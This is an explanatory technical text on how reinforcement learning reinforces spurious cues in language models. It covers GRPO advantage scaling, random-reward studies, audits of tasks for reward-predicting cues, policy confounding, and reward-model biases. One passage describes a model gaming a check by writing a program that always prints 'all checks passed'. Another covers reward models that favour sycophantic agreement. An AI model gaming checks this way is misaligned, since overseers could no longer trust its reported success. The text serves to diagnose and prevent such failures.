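Under GRPO, a reward model that scores a stylistic tic slightly higher can have a large effect. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the reward model gives 0.81 to the four with the tic and 0.80 to the other four. The mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the four answers with the tic had been right and the others wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.01 into the full training signal. When the answers also differ in quality, the standard deviation is larger and the tic has less effect on the advantages. A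 slight bias in the reward model therefore matters most when the answers would otherwise score about the same, which may be why harmless habits of style, such as OpenAI's goblins, can grow so quickly.

Spurious cues in the input work differently because every rollout for a prompt shares them. In the earlier example, the developer's factual questions all carried the tag "[short answer]". Each group contains rollouts for only one prompt, so GRPO never compares tagged and untagged versions of the same question. The rewards show only that searching succeeded on this prompt, and GRPO then strengthens whatever in the model led from the prompt to the search.

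A toy model with two weights illustrates the consequence. Let the score for searching be

a × need + b × tag

where need is +1 for factual questions and −1 for sums, and tag is +1 when the tag is there and −1 when it isn't. A positive score favours the search and a negative one the calculator. On every training question the two features agree, so each update changes a and b by the same amount, and if both start at zero they end up equal. On a sum with a tag, they contribute −a and +a, and the model is undecided.

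Now suppose the tag registers twice as strongly in the model as the need for a fact, so tag takes the values +2 and −2. Then b grows twice as fast as a, and the tag contributes 2 × 2a = 4a to the score. On a tagged sum, the total is 4a − a = 3a, so the model searches. Real models have billions of parameters, but the example shows why a plain, regular cue can outweigh the feature that matters even though both predict success equally well.

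### Fine-tuning on the winners

Developers sometimes keep only the rollouts that succeeded and fine-tune the model to imitate them. This copies everything that goes along with success. If p is the share of outputs that contain a tic, the share among the winners is

p′ = p × P(success | tic) / [p × P(success | tic) + (1 − p) × P(success | no tic)]

Suppose the tic occurs in 20% of outputs, and outputs succeed 60% of the time with it and 45% of the time without it. The tic then appears in 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36) = 25% of successful outputs. If the model reproduces this share after each round and the success rates stay the same, the share rises to 31% after the second round and 37% after the third. Each round multiplies the odds of the tic by 0.60 / 0.45, or 4/3, so more than half of the outputs would contain it after five rounds.

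The gap in success rates could arise even if the tic doesn't help. The following equal mix of easy and hard questions produces exactly the same figures.

| Questions | Outputs with the tic | Success with the tic | Success without the tic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 72% | 72% |
| Hard | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| All | 20% | 60% | 45% |

The tic doesn't affect whether an answer wins on either kind of question, but it is more common on the easy ones, which supply most of the winners. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so on average it neither encourages nor discourages the tic. In fine-tuning on the pooled winners, 25% of the examples contain the tic. A model that learned a separate rate for each kind of question would still use the tic in 30% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard ones, whereas a model that learned a general habit would use it more overall.

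GRPO still reinforces a verbal tic when the tic correlates with success among answers to the same question. For example, careful answers might succeed more often and also contain "let's dive in" more often. GRPO would then reinforce both the phrase and the carefulness.

### How a cue becomes a reinforcer

Some training methods assign credit before the final reward arrives. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method on which GRPO builds, usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward will follow from the current point in a rollout. This prediction is the value estimate V. The learning signal at each step is

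δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

where γ, the discount, makes later reward count for slightly less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than the critic predicted, and the update strengthens the action that led there.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3 and the model then does something that makes a cue appear, such as running a program that prints "all checks passed". In training, rewards followed this message about 80% of the time, so the estimate rises to 0.8. With no reward yet and a discount of 0.99,

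δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.49

The update strengthens the action, although nothing has paid out. The message now works like the trainer's click, as a conditioned reinforcer.

This is how a critic should work if the message reflects real progress. But the model may be able to produce the message without making progress, for instance by writing a program that always prints it. If the rollout then fails, the critic's estimate drops from 0.8 to 0. Under this one-step rule, the last action receives the signal of −0.8, while the action that produced the message keeps its +0.49. Many implementations therefore blend in the signals from later steps. If these count in full, the early action receives 0.49 − 0.99 × 0.8 = −0.3, which correctly reflects the failure. Repeated failures also lower the critic's estimate after the message.

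Oertell, Zhan and colleagues mention in a research note on training with random rewards that GRPO has no critic. The effect therefore can't arise this way in ordinary GRPO. A reward model can still favour the message directly, and the message then raises the final score.

### Training on random rewards

A direct test of accidental reinforcement is to reward a model at random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards appeared to give nearly three quarters of the benefit.

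Before training on spurious rewards, the model wrote 65% of its solutions as computer code, which it did not run. The training raised that share to over 90%, and these solutions were more often right. But Shao and colleagues often found no gain in other model families, including Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2.

Mao and colleagues later found large gains in some versions of OLMo 2 as well. They took saved copies (checkpoints) from different stages of its development and trained each on newly generated arithmetic problems, using a coin flip to decide the reward. At the end of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, random rewards added 4.3 points on average, compared with 79.5 for correct rewards. A slightly later checkpoint, saved after the developers began adding more selected and task-focused text, rose 26.8 points from 13.5% with random rewards.

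Four of the eight runs with this later checkpoint accounted for most of that gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was also unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the rollouts or the model made the difference. They generated rollouts from both checkpoints, assigned rewards at random and trained each checkpoint on both sets, so the two learners received identical texts with identical rewards. They ran each combination 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

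| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same rollouts, so something about the learner matters. The rollouts matter too, since both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's rollouts. The 80% figure comes from a single run, which rose by 66.5 points. The gains of all 16 runs in that row add up to only about 72 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

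In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every maths problem with random tokens and again rewarded the model by coin flip. In one condition, they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, they made the whole prompt random. They ran each condition 32 times, starting from a checkpoint that scored 20.5%, and tested the trained models on real problems.

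With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%. Without it, every evaluation in every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%, although training had changed the parameters by a similar amount. The model had no question to answer and the reward carried no information, so the improvement must have come from behaviour the instruction elicited, such as working step by step or stating the answer in the expected form. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be shallow, and that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

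### Rival explanations

Random pushes cancel on average, and Shao and colleagues attribute the gain they still produce to clipping, a safety limit that GRPO takes from PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, away from its value when the model produced the rollout. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* illustrate the bias with a token whose probability is 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, above any possible probability, so clipping never restrains upward pushes, but it cancels downward pushes below 0.68. For a token at 0.05, the limits are 0.04 and 0.06, so clipping restrains both directions. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, which strengthens established habits such as writing code.

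Experiments by Oertell and colleagues with the same Qwen model provide some support for this. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the policy gradient more faithfully than PPO and GRPO do. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance events of a run) and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start.

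Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their Qwen model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Mao and colleagues also observed gains in a set of 55 runs in which clipping never took effect. Clipping may contribute to some results, but it can't be necessary for all of them.

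Clipping might instead act by lowering entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over different outputs. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests this may be the main effect of random rewards. A model that is usually right when it is confident would then benefit from becoming more confident. But in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy rose both in runs where entropy fell and in runs where it increased.

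A more mundane possibility is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on a 2025 competition, and on an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards brought stable improvement.

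In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the gains to middle layers that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions and later layers that adapt to the result. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500. It doesn't easily explain OLMo 2's gains on new arithmetic problems, although that model's later training did include similar material.

Chen and colleagues propose that the quality of the rollouts decides who benefits. When most rollouts are correct, a random reward has few wrong ones to land on. They define the damage as the advantage that the correct rollouts would have received from an accurate grader but did not get. With n correct rollouts in a group of G, its expected value is

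n(G − n) / G

In a group of eight rollouts, the expected damage is 2 when four are correct and 0.875 when seven are. As further evidence, the researchers report gains in a stronger version of Llama trained on another model's outputs, and no comparable gains in a smaller Qwen model. But they also say the models this Llama version derives from show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't cleanly rule out memorisation.

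The formula explains less than it seems to. It also gives 0.875 when only one of the eight rollouts is correct, and a further theorem about models that are mostly right only partly breaks this symmetry. More importantly, random rewards give correct rollouts no net advantage on average, so the expected damage is the whole signal an accurate grader would have supplied. A strong model loses a smaller signal, and its results fluctuate less, but neither fact shows where an improvement comes from. In the experiment with identical rollouts, the learners also differed in a way that the quality of the rollouts can't explain by itself.

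The remaining explanation, which Mao and colleagues favour, is the dispositions of the starting model. A model may have a useful approach that it uses inconsistently, and chance updates sometimes make that approach dominant. This explanation is compatible with the code in Qwen, the differences between OLMo checkpoints and the effect of the maths instruction, but it is the least specific because it does not predict which runs will improve.

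*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, since the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Whatever the answer, anyone judging a training method can use the advice in the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, which recommends running a control with spurious rewards and testing on several model families. If random rewards improve the model nearly as much as the intended reward does, the gain is no evidence that the intended reward taught it anything. The control also needs several seeds, because single runs vary so much.

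### How far the comparison with free food holds

A coin-flip reward resembles the timer that fed Skinner's pigeons. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of experiments, and neither established it. The outcomes are more alike than the mechanisms.

In both cases, the behaviour that increases was mostly there already. Qwen wrote code in 65% of its solutions before training with random rewards, just as pigeons turn, bob and peck without a food timer. Which behaviour increases also depends on the learner's history. The same random rewards affected model families differently, as free food did doves and chickens.

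Skinner's loop reinforces behavior that happens close in time to the reward, but GRPO gives the first word of a rollout as much credit as the last, so a cue only has to appear somewhere in the same rollout. When no food follows, a pigeon's response fades gradually, whereas GRPO makes every rollout that scored below the group's average less likely.

The third difference is that under an unclipped policy gradient with random rewards, a habit does not grow on average just because it is already frequent. Skinner's rituals did, because the more often a pigeon performed one, the more often food happened to follow it. Suppose a habit has a probability of 0.75 and the reward does not depend on it. Each occurrence raises the habit's log-odds in proportion to 0.25, and each non-occurrence lowers them in proportion to 0.75, so the average change is proportional to 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Clipping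 could restore some of this feedback where it is active, and so could a grader that prefers the habit, but then the cause is no longer pure coincidence.

The pigeon dispute was largely about whether different birds developed different rituals, and a developer can run a similar test by training several copies of a model with different seeds. Chance is a plausible explanation for a strange habit that appears in only one copy, but a habit that appears in all of them is more likely to come from the grader, the tasks or the starting model.

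## Checking tasks and environments for cues that predict reward

Developers can find many spurious cues before training with a simple count over the tasks. Comparing several trained copies of a model can also help explain a strange habit, but only after the developer has paid to train them.

### The attribute table

The basic check has four steps:

1. List the surface attributes of the tasks, such as tags, templates, file names, position in the dataset, length and source. For an interactive environment, add the starting point and the location of each object.
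2. Record which behaviour earns the reward on each task. If there is no single right action, run the model several times before training and record what the successful rollouts did.
3. Count how often each attribute occurs with each rewarded behaviour, and calculate how much it raises the odds.
4. Ask whether someone who solved the task properly would need the attribute. If not, flag it.

The usual measure for the third step is the odds ratio. Suppose the developer training a model to choose between search and a calculator exports a new set of 500 factual questions and 500 sums. This time the script puts the tag "[short answer]" on 450 of the factual questions and 50 of the sums. The odds that a question needs search are 450/50 = 9 with the tag and 50/450 = 1/9 without it, so the odds ratio is 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81.

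| Attribute | Factual questions that have it | Sums that have it | Odds ratio | Would a solver need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag "[short answer]" | 450 | 50 | 81 | No |
| File name contains "trivia" | 40 | 0 | about 88 | No |
| Starts with "who", "when" or "where" | 300 | 20 | 36 | Yes |
| Longer than 20 words | 300 | 200 | 2.25 | No |
| In the first half of the dataset | 260 | 240 | 1.2 | No |

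The zero in the second row would make the ratio infinite, so the table uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count. That row has the highest ratio but affects only 40 questions, so the tag is the more urgent problem. The opening word also has a high ratio, but it is part of the question's meaning. Length deserves a flag because lengthening a sum doesn't make it a factual question. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

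How strong a flagged correlation must be before it changes the model's choice of tool is a matter for experiment.

### Automated search with UNMASK

A developer can only count the attributes she thinks of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers. Their main test case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search runs as follows:

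1. **Proposing patterns.** The language model GPT-4o receives 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without the correct labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for instance whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Checking the code.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each line of code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. After the removal of near-duplicates, 172 candidates remained.
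3. **Validating the correlation.** A program looks for associations between patterns and labels in 70% of the examples and retests them in the other 30%. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and has to pass a significance test that allows for the number of comparisons. Without that allowance, 172 patterns and three labels would mean 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass at the 5% level by luck. The ten best-scoring patterns go on to the next step.
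4. **Verifying the cause.** GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Before the last step, a cheaper screen uses only existing examples to check whether the classifier predicts the pattern's usual label unusually often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in model fees, mostly for the edits.

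Several of the ten patterns were already known, such as many shared words in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, and negation in contradictions. The researchers tested two classifiers trained on MNLI and found that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The three patterns that only BERT used were equally available to RoBERTa, so counting patterns in the training data could not have predicted the difference.

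Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, which paired words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Neither classifier passed the test for relying on it, but the test had only 27 edited examples. The average fall they report, 7.4 points, is close to the 7.9 points for negation, which passed with 421 examples, so the classifiers may well have relied on both patterns.

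The pipeline can't fully separate spurious cues from patterns that a solver needs. In film reviews, words like "terrible" had odds ratios around 5, but removing them barely changed the classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect. On a dataset of online comments, insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect of all, and the pipeline classed them as a spurious cue for toxicity. A toxicity classifier has good reason to respond to insults, so someone still has to judge each result.

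The same dataset shows why it helps to look beyond single words. The ten words most strongly associated with toxic comments were all insults, but UNMASK also found that mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation predicted the toxic label. Its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had labelled by hand, even though UNMASK did not use those labels.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models that contains preferred ("chosen") and rejected answers. They analysed its six subsets separately. These are some of the patterns they found:

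| Subset | Pattern in the answer | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen answers | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen answers | 2.8 |

They did not test a reward model here, so these figures show only correlations in the benchmark, not what any reward model has learned. Some of the correlations may also be harmless. For example, the right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to contain apologies. In one subset, none of the 95 candidates passed, which could mean either that the subset has no surface cues or that the code could not express them.

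UNMASK can only find patterns that a line of code can calculate from the text, which rules out most cues of topic or style. Its edits can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found the label unchanged in 94. Edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

One of the pipeline's filters could hide the most important cues. It discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition. In the developer's first dataset, the tag appeared on every factual question, so this filter would have removed it. The filter is optional, and anyone who adapts the method to training tasks should check what it removes.

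### When the cue never varies

An odds ratio requires tasks with and without the attribute. An attribute that is the same in every task can't be checked this way and is easy to overlook.

The video game CoinRun is the best-known case. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. Its generator can produce unlimited levels with obstacles that vary widely in difficulty, but the agent always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. As a result, the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained learned to head for the right-hand end.

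A success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent's 3.63-point advantage may simply come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. It ran past the coin instead of seeking it out. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

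How much variation is enough depends on the environment. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels helped considerably. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner as the goal, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent got better at reaching randomly placed cheese, but it kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. An audit should therefore record how much an attribute varies, as well as whether it varies.

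Sometimes it isn't clear which attribute is spurious. In another maze, the goal was always a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always appeared together in the training goal, so only the developer could say which one she intended the agent to pursue.

### Rewards that lead the wrong way

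In CoinRun, the reward at least marks the intended goal. In other environments, the placement of legitimate rewards can lead the agent away from the best strategy. *Superstition in the Network* tested A2C, a standard training method, on games designed this way.

In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a few coins nearby and more coins further away, and can't go back after choosing. The trained agents found the better path on two small levels but took the nearby coins on a larger one. They scored 2 points there, compared with 4 for the best of six planning programs.

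In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first and grows into a flower worth 10 points. The agent found a route around the flowers and became faster at following it. This left the flowers less time to grow, so the agent's score fell. It averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planning program. The comparison is not quite fair, because the planning programs could simulate the results of their moves.

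In the game Invest, the banker that the agents used took 3 points and returned 5 after 30 time steps. All five training runs produced an agent that walked to a far corner and back, although waiting beside the banker would have let it invest again sooner. Some agents always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. The walk took about as long as the payment took to arrive, so the layout of the game probably explains why every agent went to a corner, while chance decided which one.

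An attribute table would reveal no problem in these games, since the agent should collect the coins, flowers and payments. A better check is to write a few simple strategies by hand, such as waiting before collecting, and see whether any outscores the trained agent. Listing every delay between an action and its reward also helps, because training may reinforce whatever the agent does in the meantime.

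### Cues that the model's own behaviour creates

The Flower agent changed its own training data by moving faster. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a more general problem of this kind, called policy confounding, in which an observation correlates with reward only because the agent keeps following the same course of action. This can happen even when the tasks contain no spurious cue.

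Their main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze:

1. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal. It has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end, for a reward of +1. The wrong goal costs 1 point and each step costs 0.1.
2. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it. Early in training the agent wanders, so it may reach any cell after either signal. It needs to remember the colour.
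3. Later the agent settles on the shortest routes. It takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one.
4. From then on, its location reveals the colour. The agent can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

The results in an attribute table depend on when it is compiled. Suppose the agent passes through the middle of the maze 1,000 times, 500 after a green signal and 500 after a purple one. While it is still wandering, it might be on the upper path 250 times after green and 250 times after purple, which gives an odds ratio of 1. Once it has settled, those counts are 500 and 0.

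The formal definition compares what the agent sees with what would happen if someone intervened. Let s be the full situation, including everything the agent could remember, and let Φ(s) be a summary that keeps only part of it, such as the location. The policy π confounds the summary if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(sₜ)), aₜ)

or

Pr^π(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | Φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | do(Φ(sₜ)), aₜ)

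The first line is about the reward R, and the second is about the probability of what comes next. The left-hand sides cover only situations that the agent reaches under its policy. The "do" on the right means putting the agent in a situation with that summary, whatever else is true, including situations it would never reach on its own. Under the settled policy, the agent always gets +1 when it reaches the green goal. If someone placed it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

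Suau and colleagues tested this by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembered the signal could still have reached the right goal, but agents trained with PPO could no longer choose correctly. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell once the agents settled on fixed routes, while their scores on the normal maze stayed high.

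To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the colour of the signal in the agent's recorded observations. After 10,000 training steps, the change strongly affected the agent's choices near the end of the upper path. After 100,000 steps, it affected them only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal along the path, then stopped doing so as training continued.

More varied experience often prevented this. An agent trained with DQN, which reuses old experience, kept performing well on the icy maze when it stored its last 100,000 steps, but got worse when it stored only 10,000. PPO agents also kept performing well when a random action replaced theirs 20% of the time. But random actions were not enough in another environment, a corridor where the agent had to pick up a key before going to a door. The agent always started beside the key in training, so it learned to assume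 that it had the key whenever it was near the door.

These environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. But GRPO also trains mainly on a model's recent rollouts, so the same thing could happen to a language model. Suppose the developer removes every tag from her questions. The model learns to search on factual questions and not on sums, so search results appear in its context only when the question is factual. It might then learn to answer from the text whenever search results are present. If a user pastes search results above a sum, the model may fail to use the calculator. The developer could not find this cue by counting anything in the training questions, because the search results are not in them.

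### Combinations and repeated checks

A table that lists one attribute at a time can also miss cues that predict reward only in combination. Suppose the developer's questions come from two files whose export scripts used the tag in opposite ways.

| File and tag | Factual questions | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| File A, with tag | 250 | 0 |
| File A, without tag | 0 | 250 |
| File B, with tag | 0 | 250 |
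| File B, without tag | 250 | 0 |

The tag appears on 250 factual questions and 250 sums, so its odds ratio is 1. The same is true of the file, but together the two predict the right tool every time. Some of UNMASK's patterns combine conditions, but UNMASK can only test the combinations that the language model proposes. Testing every combination quickly becomes unwieldy, since 40 attributes form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

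A check that takes less compute is to train a small classifier on only the attributes that a solver should not need, without the text of the questions. If it predicts the right tool for new questions much more than half the time, some attribute or combination of attributes reveals the right tool. The developer can then remove attributes one by one to find out which.

To find cues that the policy creates, the developer has to apply the table to rollouts during training. The attributes should then include what the model has already done and seen, such as whether it has called a tool or how many steps it has taken. An odds ratio that starts near 1 and climbs is worth investigating, but it can also be a sign of success, because a model that searches only when it should will produce a strong correlation between search results and factual questions. To tell the difference, the developer has to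 start the model from a point it would not normally reach, as the ice did in the maze. One example is an arithmetic problem with search results already in the context.

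## Checking graders and reward models for features they favour by accident

Balanced tasks are of little use if the grader gives extra reward for something irrelevant. A developer can check for this before training by giving the grader pairs of answers that differ in only one feature and comparing the scores. The check works for any grader that scores text, but it is most useful for reward models because they have no written criteria.

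### How a reward model learns from preferences

For each prompt in the training data, an annotator (a person or another language model) has chosen one of two answers and rejected the other. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

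Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Over all the pairs, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Each update raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model had scored the rejected answer higher.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the label records only which answer they chose. The reward model has to infer the reason from whatever the chosen answers have in common.

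Suppose the annotators cared only about accuracy, but the more accurate answers also tended to have section headings. In 200 pairs, only one of the two answers has headings, and that answer won 140 times. If the reward model had no other way to tell the answers apart, the best-fitting bonus for headings would be

ln(140 / 60) = 0.85

This reproduces the observed win rate, since σ(0.85) is 70%. The calculation doesn't depend on why the annotators chose as they did. A reward model that measured accuracy perfectly would give no weight to the headings, but real reward models measure it imperfectly, so headings gain some weight as a stand-in for accuracy.

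### Scoring matched pairs

To measure such a bonus, the developer needs counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same prompt differ only in whether they have the feature. For each pair, she subtracts the score without the feature from the score with it. She then reports the mean shift (the average difference) and the win rate (the share of pairs in which the answer with the feature scores higher).

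She needs both the win rate and the mean shift because a feature can raise the score in most pairs and still lower the average. If it adds 0.1 points in nine pairs out of ten and subtracts 2 points in the tenth, its win rate is 90% but its mean shift is −0.11. The small, regular bonus still matters because GRPO can magnify it when answers are otherwise equal.

The mean shift also has to be compared with the reward model's typical score differences, because reward models use different scales. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports average gaps between chosen and rejected answers of 10.68 points for one reward model and 2.81 for another on the same benchmark. A shift of 0.5 would be about 5% of the first gap and 18% of the second. For a developer who uses GRPO, the best comparison is with the usual spread of scores among rollouts for one prompt.

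A simple program can insert a fixed phrase such as "let's dive in". Most other features require a language model to rewrite the answer, which may also change the answer's quality. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", where the feature being tested was answering the question directly before adding context.

One answer was muddled, suggesting both that cattle have wings and that they can't fly. The rewriter added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But this edit also gave the answer a clear and correct conclusion. In a better answer, the rewriter moved the conclusion from the beginning to the end and kept the facts the same, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This 1.31-point drop is less than half the size of the first change, and it is the better estimate of how much directness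 affects the score.

Rewriting can also polish an answer in ways that nobody asked for. The developer can correct for this by having the same model rewrite each answer twice, once with the feature and once without it. These invented figures are for 200 answers that originally had no headings:

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 |
| Rewritten without headings | 2.25 |
| Rewritten with headings | 2.40 |

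If she compared against the originals, she would attribute 0.40 points to headings, but 0.25 of that comes from the rewriting. Suppose the version with headings beats the other rewrite in 112 of the 200 pairs, or 56%. Chance alone would produce a win rate anywhere from about 43% to 57%, so she would need more pairs to tell whether headings help. He and colleagues mention earlier research that uses a similar correction, called double rewriting.

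### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of the field: three from the Skywork series, built on different language models, and one from AllenAI. The fifth was an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length, they used school maths problems because they could check that a longer answer was still correct. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one. The last column shows the results after a correction described below.

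| Reward model | Correct answer, normal length | Correct answer, padded | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at normal length, so its 83.7% on padded answers reflects a preference for length, not skill at maths. The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such corrections can go too far. It may be reasonable to mark a correct answer down for padding, but not to score it below a wrong one.

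To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A sensible grader would prefer the plain version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer made graders more likely to prefer a plain wrong one, which cut their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of cases.

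The order of options in a multiple-choice question also affected the scores. Four of the five models were more accurate when the right option came first than when it came last, while DeBERTa was more accurate when it came last.

The test for sycophancy, here meaning undue agreement with the user, added a suggested answer to questions that the reward models had otherwise judged correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured it in between 23.7% of cases (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa).

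The last bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers, calculated how probable each was under each of ten language models relative to the other models, and correlated these figures with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

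This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because it doesn't use matched pairs, so answers typical of that model may simply have been better. Reward models also don't always favour the language model they were built on. The smallest Skywork model had a slightly negative correlation with the style of its base model.

### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

The correction in the table is what Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and calculates the score from it. The method removes the part of h that tracks the unwanted feature:

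1. Collect answers with and without the feature, such as padded and normal versions of the same solutions.
2. Average the hidden states of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. For each new answer, replace h with h − α(p · h)p. With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along p.
4. Calculate the score from the new hidden state as usual.

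Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, one for padding and one for correctness, and the score is their sum. A padded wrong answer with (4, 1) scores 5, which is higher than the 4 scored by a short right answer with (1, 3). The padding direction is p = (1, 0). Removing it from both hidden states leaves (0, 1) for the wrong answer and (0, 3) for the right one, so the right answer now scores higher, 3 to 1.

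The method worked well for hedging, where the average penalty of 22.6 points shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. It significantly improved accuracy on padded answers in three of the four newer models and reduced the effect of answer order in only some models.

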